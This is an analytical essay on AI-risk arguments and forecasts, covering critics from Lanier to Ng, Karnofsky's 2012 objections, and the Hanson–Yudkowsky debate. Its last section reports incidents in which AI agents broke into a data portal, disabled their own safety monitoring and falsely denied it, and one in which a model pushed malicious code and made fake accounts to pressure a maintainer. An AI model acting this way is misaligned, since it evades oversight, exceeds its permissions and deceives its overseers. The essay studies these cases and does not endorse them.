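"Rapture of the nerds" is the clearest example of a label. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod used a version of it in a 1998 novel, and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross made it the title of a comic novel in 2012. The phrase compares people who expect superhuman AI with Christians who expect God to lift them up to heaven. Both groups expect a sudden event to end ordinary history, but the phrase doesn't identify a false premise, and it suits hopeful futurists such as Ray Kurzweil better than people who expect the machines to kill them. Freddie deBoer was still writing about "the AI rapture" in late 2025, in his essay *The Rage of the AI Guy*.

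The journalist John Horgan, introducing an interview with Yudkowsky for Scientific American, grouped Yudkowsky's beliefs with the belief that Jesus rose from the dead, as things smart people believe that he finds "preposterous". To his credit, he then let Yudkowsky explain his views. A reviewer in the New Statesman (2025) wrote that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and that treating him as one harms everybody. These remarks might describe the man fairly, but they don't address whether machines will pursue aims their makers did not intend.

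Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, called people who worried about AI Luddites. Russell recounts in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that Etzioni likened Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Turing, Wiener and Good had all worried too, so it was easy to check that the concern wasn't limited to ignorant people. Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions often leave out AI's benefits, but this doesn't address whether AI is dangerous. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, compares the complaint to accusing engineers who study reactor meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity.

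Supporters of the concern also appeal to status. In a 2020 review of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, Alexander valued it partly, and half jokingly, as an "artifact" proving that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Russell's standing is some evidence, for the reasons Goldman gives, but readers can't tell from it which steps of the argument are sound.

### Reasons

In November 2014 the website Edge, where scientists and writers answer one another's essays, published *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's long attack on the fear of AI (Lanier, 2014). Much of the essay is about religion. Lanier compared the arrival of superintelligence to the end of days, and the technology companies to a priesthood that grows rich on other people's labour, but he also gave reasons for his view.

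One was that even if progress is speeding up, we may not be close to the goal, because we don't know how far away it is. This is a good objection to anyone who confidently predicts when very capable AI will arrive. Another was about what he called the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. If somebody invents a cheap assassination drone, he wrote, it matters little whether terrorists or an algorithm send it out, so society should concentrate on controlling the drones. That argument works well for machines that plan no better than terrorists, but less well for a machine that could outwit the people guarding the drones, which is the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about.

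Several of the people Edge invited to respond dismissed arguments that the main advocates of the concern did not make. The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that the worriers seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, could not see why an AI would benefit from making itself unalterable. Pinker wrote that people who imagine AI taking over are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, even though being smart is not the same as wanting something.

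MIRI replied four days after Lanier's essay with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that he and Bostrom did not rely on Moore's law, and that both expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI researchers did. He agreed with Pinker that intelligence brings no particular desires. The worry, which Bostrom and Omohundro had already set out in print, was that a machine with some quite different goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would take resources and protect that goal. This also answers Kelly. Kelly and Pinker had not found a flaw in the argument, and they seem not to have come across it. Muehlhauser guessed that the contributors had not had time to read Bostrom's new book.

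But he overstated his case when he wrote that taking over the world is a good idea for almost any goal. That is plausible only for open-ended goals, so Pinker's underlying question of why engineers would build a machine with such a goal remained fair. Pinker still kept the "alpha-male" objection in a later essay.

Stuart Russell also replied on Edge. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he wrote that nobody needed proof that AI would end the world, only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". A possibility that small justifies asking some good people to look into it, but a great many other dangers would meet the same low bar.

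The most quoted line of the period came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His reason, he told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, was that he could see no "realistic path" from the systems he worked on to the ones people feared. In a longer version of the Mars remark, in the post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he added that it was "just not productive" to work on the problem yet, since it might be hundreds or thousands of years away. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that by the time of a conference in March 2016, Ng had shortened the remark to a single sentence about killer robots and Mars.

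Ng's argument assumes that the danger is far off and that early work on it is useless. Russell answered that the right time to start depends on how long the preparation takes. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were already spending heavily on making AI more capable.

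Ng was also an outlier on the dates. MIRI had quoted a survey of the most-cited living AI researchers, whose median answers put a 10% chance on human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. If preparation takes twenty years, someone who accepted those medians in 2015 should have seen a chance of between 10% and 50% that human-level AI would arrive before the preparation was finished. Ng's other premise was stronger. Nobody in 2015 knew how engineers would build a very capable system, so theories about an imaginary design could easily have been wasted.

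The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a similar reason in an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. He warned against mistaking performance for competence. When a program correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, we assume that it understands babies and toys as a person would. In 2015 this was a sound reason not to infer too much from the latest results, and it bears on claim (a), that very capable AI is coming within decades. His objection to claim (b), unintended aims, was weaker. He thought a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing people. Russell replied that the program could understand the trouble and still not count it as a problem if its goal didn't mention it.

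In its 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a panel of leading AI researchers dismissed the concern without giving reasons that readers could check. The panel wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Russell found no argument or evidence for this in the report, and suspected that the panel was defending its field against what felt like an attack. His suspicion is about the panel's motive, so it doesn't show that the panel was wrong.

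### Cegłowski in Zagreb

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the fullest popular dismissal in an October 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (Idle Words). He opened with the old worry that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, which he called a legitimate concern. The contrast with AI was well chosen, because physicists could calculate the answer, which people worried about AI could not do.

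The talk is full of labels, including "Religion 2.0" and "nerd Apocalypse", which Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) highlights. The talk also contains at least four arguments, which deserve separate answers.

- Intelligence isn't a single dial that someone can turn up. Stephen Hawking was brilliant, but he could not have talked a cat into a carrier. Russell answered a similar argument from Kelly by pointing out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. There may be no single scale on which we beat them, but their survival still depends on us.
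- AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but out of reach of any experiment. In 2016 this was largely true, and it was a good reason for low confidence. It has become much less true of (b), because researchers can now look for unintended aims in working systems.
- Anyone who accepts the idea must rank it above every other problem. As quoted by Boing Boing (2016), Cegłowski listed malaria, war and global warming among the causes it would push aside, because trillions of future beings would be at stake. This is an objection to a way of setting priorities. A person could think the danger real and still give most of their money to malaria charities.
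- Strangers in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. In the passage reproduced by (Roughly) Daily (2023), Cegłowski contrasts an inside view, which means debating the visitors' evidence, with an outside view.

The outside view in the last example is a base rate, because it means judging the visitors by what such people are usually like. Anyone who gives an outsider's warning a starting probability of 5% has already taken the visitors' robes into account.

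*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), which MIRI published eleven weeks after the talk, addressed his arguments one by one and then discussed how people should conduct such disputes. Readers could therefore compare the two sides point by point, as Goldman recommends.

The table shows what is left of each dismissal without its label.

| Who | Label | Reason | Claim it bears on |
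|---|---|---|---|
| "Rapture of the nerds" | Religion | None | None |
| Etzioni | Luddites | Warnings leave out AI's benefits | None |
| Lanier, 2014 | Religion | Unknown distance to the goal, and control the hardware instead | (a) and (c) |
| Smolin, 2014 | None | Moore's law is not enough | (a), though the institute did not rely on it |
| Pinker, 2014 | "Alpha-male psychology" | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate | (b) |
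| Ng, 2015 | Overpopulation on Mars | No known path, so no useful work yet | (a) |
| AI researchers' panel, 2016 | Film robots | None | (a) |
| Cegłowski, 2016 | "Religion 2.0" | Intelligence isn't one quantity, and nobody can run the experiment | (a), (b) and (c) |

Many of these reasons are about (a), and they were decent reasons to doubt that very capable AI was close. The objections to (b) had answers in print before the critics raised them. To choose 1% over 5%, a layperson would have needed a demonstration that the modest version of the argument fails, and none of these critics had one.

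### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wrote the most careful criticism of the period. He had met people in 2007 who worried about AI, and GiveWell's readers kept asking him whether to donate to the Singularity Institute. According to notes on a 2011 conversation, he told the institute's staff he agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he hesitated because the famous people who ought to know about such things "mostly seem to ignore your arguments". The staff replied that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, found none, and become a donor.

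A year later Karnofsky published a long post on *LessWrong* explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. It had three main objections.

**Even a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous.** He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on an all-powerful AI, even if 100 of the world's most capable people had checked a formal argument that it was safe. The programmers might have encoded their values wrongly, chosen disastrous values, or given the machine a false picture of the world. He quoted Wei Dai, a *LessWrong* contributor, who observed that cryptographers have often proved a system secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. The plan also allowed for no feedback, and complex plans usually fail without it.

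**The institute ignored the difference between tools and agents.** Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky described both kinds of program as starting with the same step:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D.
2. A tool then shows the user A and the reasons for it, whereas an agent carries out A.

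A programmer who can separate the steps can choose the tool. The tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to study how to build a safe agent. Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro had defined an AI as a system that pursues goals by acting in the world, so the definition already contained the premise Karnofsky doubted.

**The scenario needed too many things to happen together.** The institute's work mattered only if AI arrived in a sudden jump, in a form to which its theory of friendliness applied, before less general tools had transformed the world. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant or nearly meaningless. His caution was reasonable. If a story has five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before it, its probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But this calculation applies only to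 that one story, and a catastrophe could also happen in a way the institute had not described.

These criticisms apply more to the institute's plan than to the worry behind it. Someone who thinks a carefully checked superintelligence has a 90% chance of ending in disaster is, on that point, more worried about AI than the institute was.

Karnofsky then turned to the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, and he had seen no public statement from its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, that they agreed with its specific views. It had passed up chances to test itself, for example by producing some harmless invention that strangers would recognise as good. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, with few achievements to support this, and they tended to blame other people's poor reasoning when an argument failed to persuade. In 2009 it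 had also lost $118,803 to theft, equal to 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year, which he took as a major failure of hiring or internal controls.

Karnofsky handled the disagreement well. He showed the institute a draft and promised to read up to 50,000 words of any reply it authorised. Muehlhauser commented that the complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing", and Karnofsky counted that in the institute's favour. Dario Amodei, who led the founding of Anthropic nine years later, was among those who gave him feedback on the draft.

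### Why he changed his mind

In 2016 Karnofsky described his reversal in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. By then he was helping to direct large grants, including some for AI safety. He wrote that in 2012 he had assumed that a topic this important must have a community of experts somewhere. If those experts did not endorse the institute, he thought, they most likely had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to state them. His best guess was that the counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents. When people called the idea "wacky" and "silly", he took that as further evidence that a refutation existed.

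Karnofsky started to doubt his guess about hidden counterarguments after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in machine learning. They told him their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or reluctant to discuss it in case they seemed unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason for dismissing it. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014, thought it similar to what the institute had been writing for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a problem, and many of the book's points were apparently new to people in the field. The published criticisms did not convince Karnofsky, and no AI researcher he came across used the distinction between tools and agents. By the end of the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he considered his guess falsified. He was careful not to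 treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom.

He concluded that no established field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. The question combined technical and social matters, and no branch of computer science was responsible for it.

His account explains how labels can discredit an argument without anyone examining it. Researchers who expect ridicule avoid the subject, outsiders take their silence for a considered rejection, and the apparent rejection makes the ridicule seem deserved.

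How much Karnofsky's failed search should count depends on *s*, the probability that a search like his would have found a good refutation if one existed. Finding none multiplies the odds that one exists by 1 − *s*. Someone who began at even odds and thought *s* was 80% would end at odds of 1:5, or about 17%. In the earlier illustration, that would raise the chance that the warning was right from about 3% to a little over 4%. Finding no refutation removes a reason for doubt, but it adds no evidence that AI is dangerous. A reader might also choose a lower *s*, because Karnofsky relied heavily on conversations with friends and judged for himself which criticisms were convincing.

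Other things had also influenced him. Progress in deep learning and in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools and that their workings would be hard to inspect. He had also grown closer to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and he shared a house with a former member of Bostrom's institute, though he thought his social circle was a minor factor. He did not think his earlier view had come from a fear of associating with low-status people, but admitted he had no good way to tell. He added that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones.

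### Matthews in 2015 and 2026

The journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference in 2015 expecting to hear about mosquito nets and farm animals, and found that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in *Vox* that a movement that could do great good for the poor was being distracted by speculation about a technology that did not exist. In April 2026 he retracted this in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calling it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

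He blames two rules of thumb. One was that if the danger were real, mainstream institutions would have responded, with computer scientists issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or have less reason to try. Karnofsky made the same mistake with a narrower range of silent experts. Nobody had asked whether insurers in 2015 were silent because they had studied superintelligence and found it harmless or because they had never considered it.

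The other reason was a dislike of anything that resembled "futurism". Matthews, who thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist", could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI that could outsmart people seemed to him to require too many leaps of imagination. Dismissing futurism is harder to condemn, because it gives the right answer most of the time. Matthews still thinks such speculation is fraught, and cites Tabarrok's study of the Extropians as a case where it went badly wrong.

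He concedes less than his title suggests. He says his mistake was refusing to consider that AI might become hugely important, rather than failing to agree with the people he met, who disagreed with one another about the dangers. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, and doesn't expect AI-run robot factories in the desert soon. His evidence is mostly about (a). He points to accurate short-term forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, and to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, which is on course to be too low. He also admires the careers of people he met in 2015, such as Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. All of them bet correctly that AI would become important, but AI can be important without ever threatening anyone's life.

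Matthews also concludes that he should trust this community much more. That goes a little too far, because he chose the forecasters he names after seeing how well they did. A fair score would need the forecasts of everyone in the community, including those that failed.

### What still stands from 2012

Karnofsky's first objection has held up best. Hardly anyone now proposes to switch on an all-powerful machine based on an untested proof, and Yudkowsky himself has given up hope that such a theory will arrive in time.

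The distinction between tools and agents did worst as a forecast. Companies now build and sell systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without asking permission for each step. The models that reportedly broke out of their tests in July 2026 were taking actions themselves rather than suggesting them to a user. Karnofsky was still right that the institute had assumed, without arguing for it, that agents would be built. He also predicted that anyone reckless enough to build agents in a race for power would ignore safety theory. That was at most half right, because the companies in the race employ large safety teams, although a leader of one such team says it has no concrete plan for superintelligence.

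The third objection has a mixed record. The institute's mathematical theory of friendliness had little to do with how companies built today's language models, much as Karnofsky expected. Being capable and being agreeable also became entangled, as he suggested they might, because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. But the underlying worry about unintended aims remained meaningful and is now an ordinary research subject.

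The complaint about the organisation's endorsements is out of date for claim (c), that AI could be catastrophic, because Hinton and Bengio now support that claim. It still applies to claim (d), that catastrophe is nearly certain. The complaint about feedback also still applies to (d), because no experiment short of building a superintelligence would settle whether one kills everybody. Nobody has produced good evidence that the institute's staff were exceptionally rational, and Yudkowsky's early forecasts are evidence against it. The forecasters whom Matthews praises belong to a much wider group. The theft still counts against the institute's 2009 management, but it never had any bearing on AI.

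### People who looked and were not persuaded

Two converts are a small and badly selected sample. People who change their minds are more likely to write essays about it than people who read the same books and remain unconvinced. Matthews's conversion is also not independent of Karnofsky's, since Matthews now works for the funder that Karnofsky helped build. Anyone who counts converts should also look for people who examined the argument closely and still rejected it.

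Robin Hanson is the longest-serving of these. He spent nine years as an AI researcher before becoming an economist, and debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008. After reading Bostrom's book, he wrote that he still did not see why one machine should suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks progress comes from many small improvements that spread between firms, so no single project is likely to get far ahead. In 2017 he argued that the possibility of a sudden jump was still the main reason to work on AI risk so early, but he thought such a jump improbable.

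The philosopher David Thorstad worked at a research institute in Oxford close to the effective altruists, so he had every opportunity to hear their best arguments. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* he argues that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and that one slow step can hold up a whole process. For example, Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated that doubling chip density at the usual rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, this means that *k*, the number of further improvements each improvement leads to, may fall as the machine gets better. Thorstad's argument is not conclusive, because a machine that does research might also supply the extra researchers. But he identifies the step in the argument that he rejects and explains why, which is what Karnofsky had been looking for in 2012.

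The Irish writer Mark O'Connell has been listening to predictions of AI doom for a decade. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), he describes them as feeding a "viciously recursive AI hype cycle" that serves the industry's need for investment. His experience is a reason to take his view seriously, but this is another debunking explanation and doesn't identify a mistake in the predictions.

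The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is sceptical of a narrower claim. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that AI poses many real risks but rejects the idea that it will wipe out humanity by 2030. He calls such scenarios "absurd", which is a label rather than an argument. In the same article, he defends Jacob Coxon against people who spread falsehoods about his career, and distinguishes what Coxon was in a position to know from what lay outside his expertise.

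Hanson and Thorstad raise informed objections, mainly to the sudden jump. These objections therefore weaken (d) and the most dramatic versions of (c) most. They do much less to weaken the modest argument that capable systems may pursue unintended aims and be hard to correct. A layperson who had read both men would have good reason to think Yudkowsky overconfident, but not to dismiss the subject.

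### When silence counts as rejection

Before counting experts' silence as rejection, we should check whether any of them had examined the claim. An expert who has examined it can usually state the argument in terms its supporters accept, name the step that fails and explain why. Physicists did this for the collider black holes, so a layperson could treat their lack of further interest as rejection. Smolin and Kelly did not do this for AI. The 2009 AAAI panel discussed the question but did not publish its reasons, so it falls in between.

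It also helps to ask what experts would have risked by taking the subject seriously. If they risked ridicule from colleagues, their silence is weaker evidence against the danger, because we would expect it whether or not they privately saw one. Checking this takes fairly little effort. Tallinn spent several days on it, and Karnofsky learned a good deal by asking researchers what their colleagues thought.

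The rule gives no special help to cranks. Experts never examine most of the strange theories they are sent, and they are right not to, since they would have time for little else. Under the rule, a theory nobody has read isn't penalised as if it had been refuted, but it still has the low starting odds of any outsider's theory.

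## Separate acceptance from being proved right

Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that its early bets on AI "look quite prescient". About a year earlier, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, two White House advisers had claimed the opposite. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong".

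Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which quotes both advisers, also reports Geoffrey Hinton's view that the biggest change of the last few years is that people who are "hard to dismiss" now say AI is dangerous. That is acceptance, meaning that experts, companies or governments have adopted a claim, for whatever reason. Vindication, by contrast, requires evidence that would have looked different if the claim had been false.

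Adoption by governments passes this test only weakly, because governments also take up false warnings, such as the one about swine flu in 1976. Suppose they take up 60% of the true warnings that attract this much public alarm, and 40% of the false ones. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 5% chance that a warning is true to about 7%.

The advisers' announcement is no better as proof. One weak product launch is about as likely if very capable AI arrives in 2035 as if it never arrives. The launch was some evidence against people who expected such AI within a year or two, and most of the advocates Obsolete interviewed had pushed their dates back slightly. Stuart Russell replied that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

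Berger's claim is harder to assess because he doesn't say which prediction came true. He told Smith that "exactly the stuff" his colleagues predicted years ago is now happening. But he also described their original reasoning as a bet on a low probability of a very large outcome. Such a bet can be sensible and still lose, and there is little to confirm the reasoning unless the outcome happens. To score the advocates, we need dated, written predictions and a separate verdict on each of the four claims.

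### Capability: who expected what

The best record of expectations about claim (a), that very capable AI is coming within decades, comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate. The others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

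| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

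Both groups thought all four outcomes unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off. The outcomes are far from independent, because progress in the same kind of system produced all four. If we multiplied the ratios as though they were independent, the evidence would favour the specialists' picture of AI by about 65 to 1. The true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

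The specialists may also just have expected more from technology in general. Their climate forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were less accurate than two crude forecasts, one of no change and one of current trends continuing.

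Two people worried about AI had also forecast the Olympiad result. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would reach gold by 2025, while Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, gave 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) worked out in advance how much the result should count. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so it would double his weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. He added that neither had thought very carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

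Yudkowsky won the bet when systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in July 2025, just enough for gold. But both men had thought this unlikely, and a reader who commented on the bet thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. The medal was also less informative than the headlines suggested. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, so he did well on that part.

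A much larger surprise followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The next day, the people who maintain Lean, the language in which a computer checked the proof, announced their "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

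The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 about almost exactly this event, whether AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to. They put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, the most confident quarter gave at least 50% and the least confident quarter gave 10% or less, so the proof favours the first group's forecasts over the second's by at least 5 to 1.

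Strictly, the question is still open, because it requires the Clay Mathematics Institute to recognise a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Some experts had lowered their forecasts for that reason, which was not a mistake about AI. Others had misjudged AI's ability to do the mathematics, including one who wrote that current AI seemed unable to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

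The more successful forecasters' reasoning bears on how to use base rates. Many forecasters who gave low odds pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, considered the same history but gave 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Hassabis had an interest in saying so, but he also knew things that the base rate left out.

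Forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were right or fairly close on four tests of AI ability, though 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts predicted the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecast was a task that would take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

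Claim (a) has therefore come true for a wide range of intellectual work. Those who thought the problem might be hundreds of years away, as Andrew Ng did in 2015, deserve the least credit. Advocates deserve some, but less than Berger implies, because (a) was not distinctively theirs. The most-cited AI researchers of 2014 expected human-level AI sooner than Bostrom did.

Some predictions of rapid AI progress have failed too, including Yudkowsky's early dates for transhuman AI. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and that period has another year to run. *Introducing LEAP* includes both forecasts.

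### How AI arrived: the debate of 2008

Yudkowsky did worse at predicting how AI would be built. In late 2008 he and Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI would "foom", or suddenly jump far ahead of everything else. Yudkowsky thought this would take weeks or hours. Dai and Crowley write in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that the two argued about it again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

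In Yudkowsky's picture, which came to be known as "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team would find the right design, and the machine would need little computing power. Hanson thought clever designs mattered less than computing power and content, by which he meant the knowledge a system has to work with.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews about 700 pages of the two men's arguments and scores the predictions for which strong evidence emerged over the next 15 years. It concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", and gives a reasonable range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

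Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He had suggested that consumer hardware of 2008 could run a human-level mind. Modern deep learning took off when researchers ran fairly old methods on far more powerful machines, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on chips. His defenders reply that today's algorithms could have achieved a lot on 2008 computers. That may be true, but he was forecasting how AI would actually be developed.

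Hanson's record on content is mixed. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so content did matter. But Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and that approach lost. One reader objected that on Hanson's view deep learning should not have worked at all. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading.

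Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson thinks he lost their debate. In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that events had fit his views better than Hanson's, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was unexpected on Hanson's gradualist view. He has since conceded that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his arguments had suggested, but he takes this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than he expected. Hanson thought the Go programs were weak evidence about general AI, and he still considers a sudden jump unlikely.

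If informed readers still disagree after 15 years about who won, the predictions were probably too vague to score. A commenter on the review suggested that such a forecast "might have been astrology the whole time". The review's advice to ignore anyone who boasts of a great track record without pointing to specific predictions applies to Berger as much as to Yudkowsky.

The sudden jump hasn't happened, and Mohamed El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, treats this as a refutation. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), he counts "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one, and argues that the absence should make us more sceptical. But Good's explosion begins only when machines are better than people at designing machines. Until then we would see no explosion whether Good was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. El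 Louadi's better evidence is the smooth relationship between computing power and performance, which has held over more than six orders of magnitude. That counts somewhat against jumps, though it can't rule out one at a level of ability that no system has reached.

Part of his case was also soon out of date. He wrote in November 2025 that every major advance in AI design had come from people. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, based on its own models' ratings, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. If self-improvement does produce a jump, it should appear first in the companies' figures for the next few years.

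### Unintended aims: predictions and incidents

Claim (b), that AI systems may pursue aims their makers did not intend, has a modest and a strong version. In the modest version, capable systems sometimes work towards something nobody wanted and get round the limits people set. Wiener and Omohundro expected this. In the strong version, a system behaves well while it is weak and reveals its real aim once nobody can stop it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a machine that tiles the galaxy with smiling faces.

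Recent evidence seems to support the modest version. If that version were false, capable systems would still make mistakes, but they would not work around restrictions, and they would stop when someone explained that they were doing harm.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" persistence taken too far, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

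Nineteen cases are a tiny share of the tasks such agents carry out, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. They are good evidence that this behaviour occurs outside thought experiments, but poor evidence of how often. They also don't show whether the agents had aims of their own or pursued their assigned tasks too hard. The difference hardly matters for the modest claim, because Omohundro's chess robot was also pursuing its assigned task, which was to win at chess.

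A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, comes closer to separating the explanations. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and the testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking. The institute says no harm resulted.

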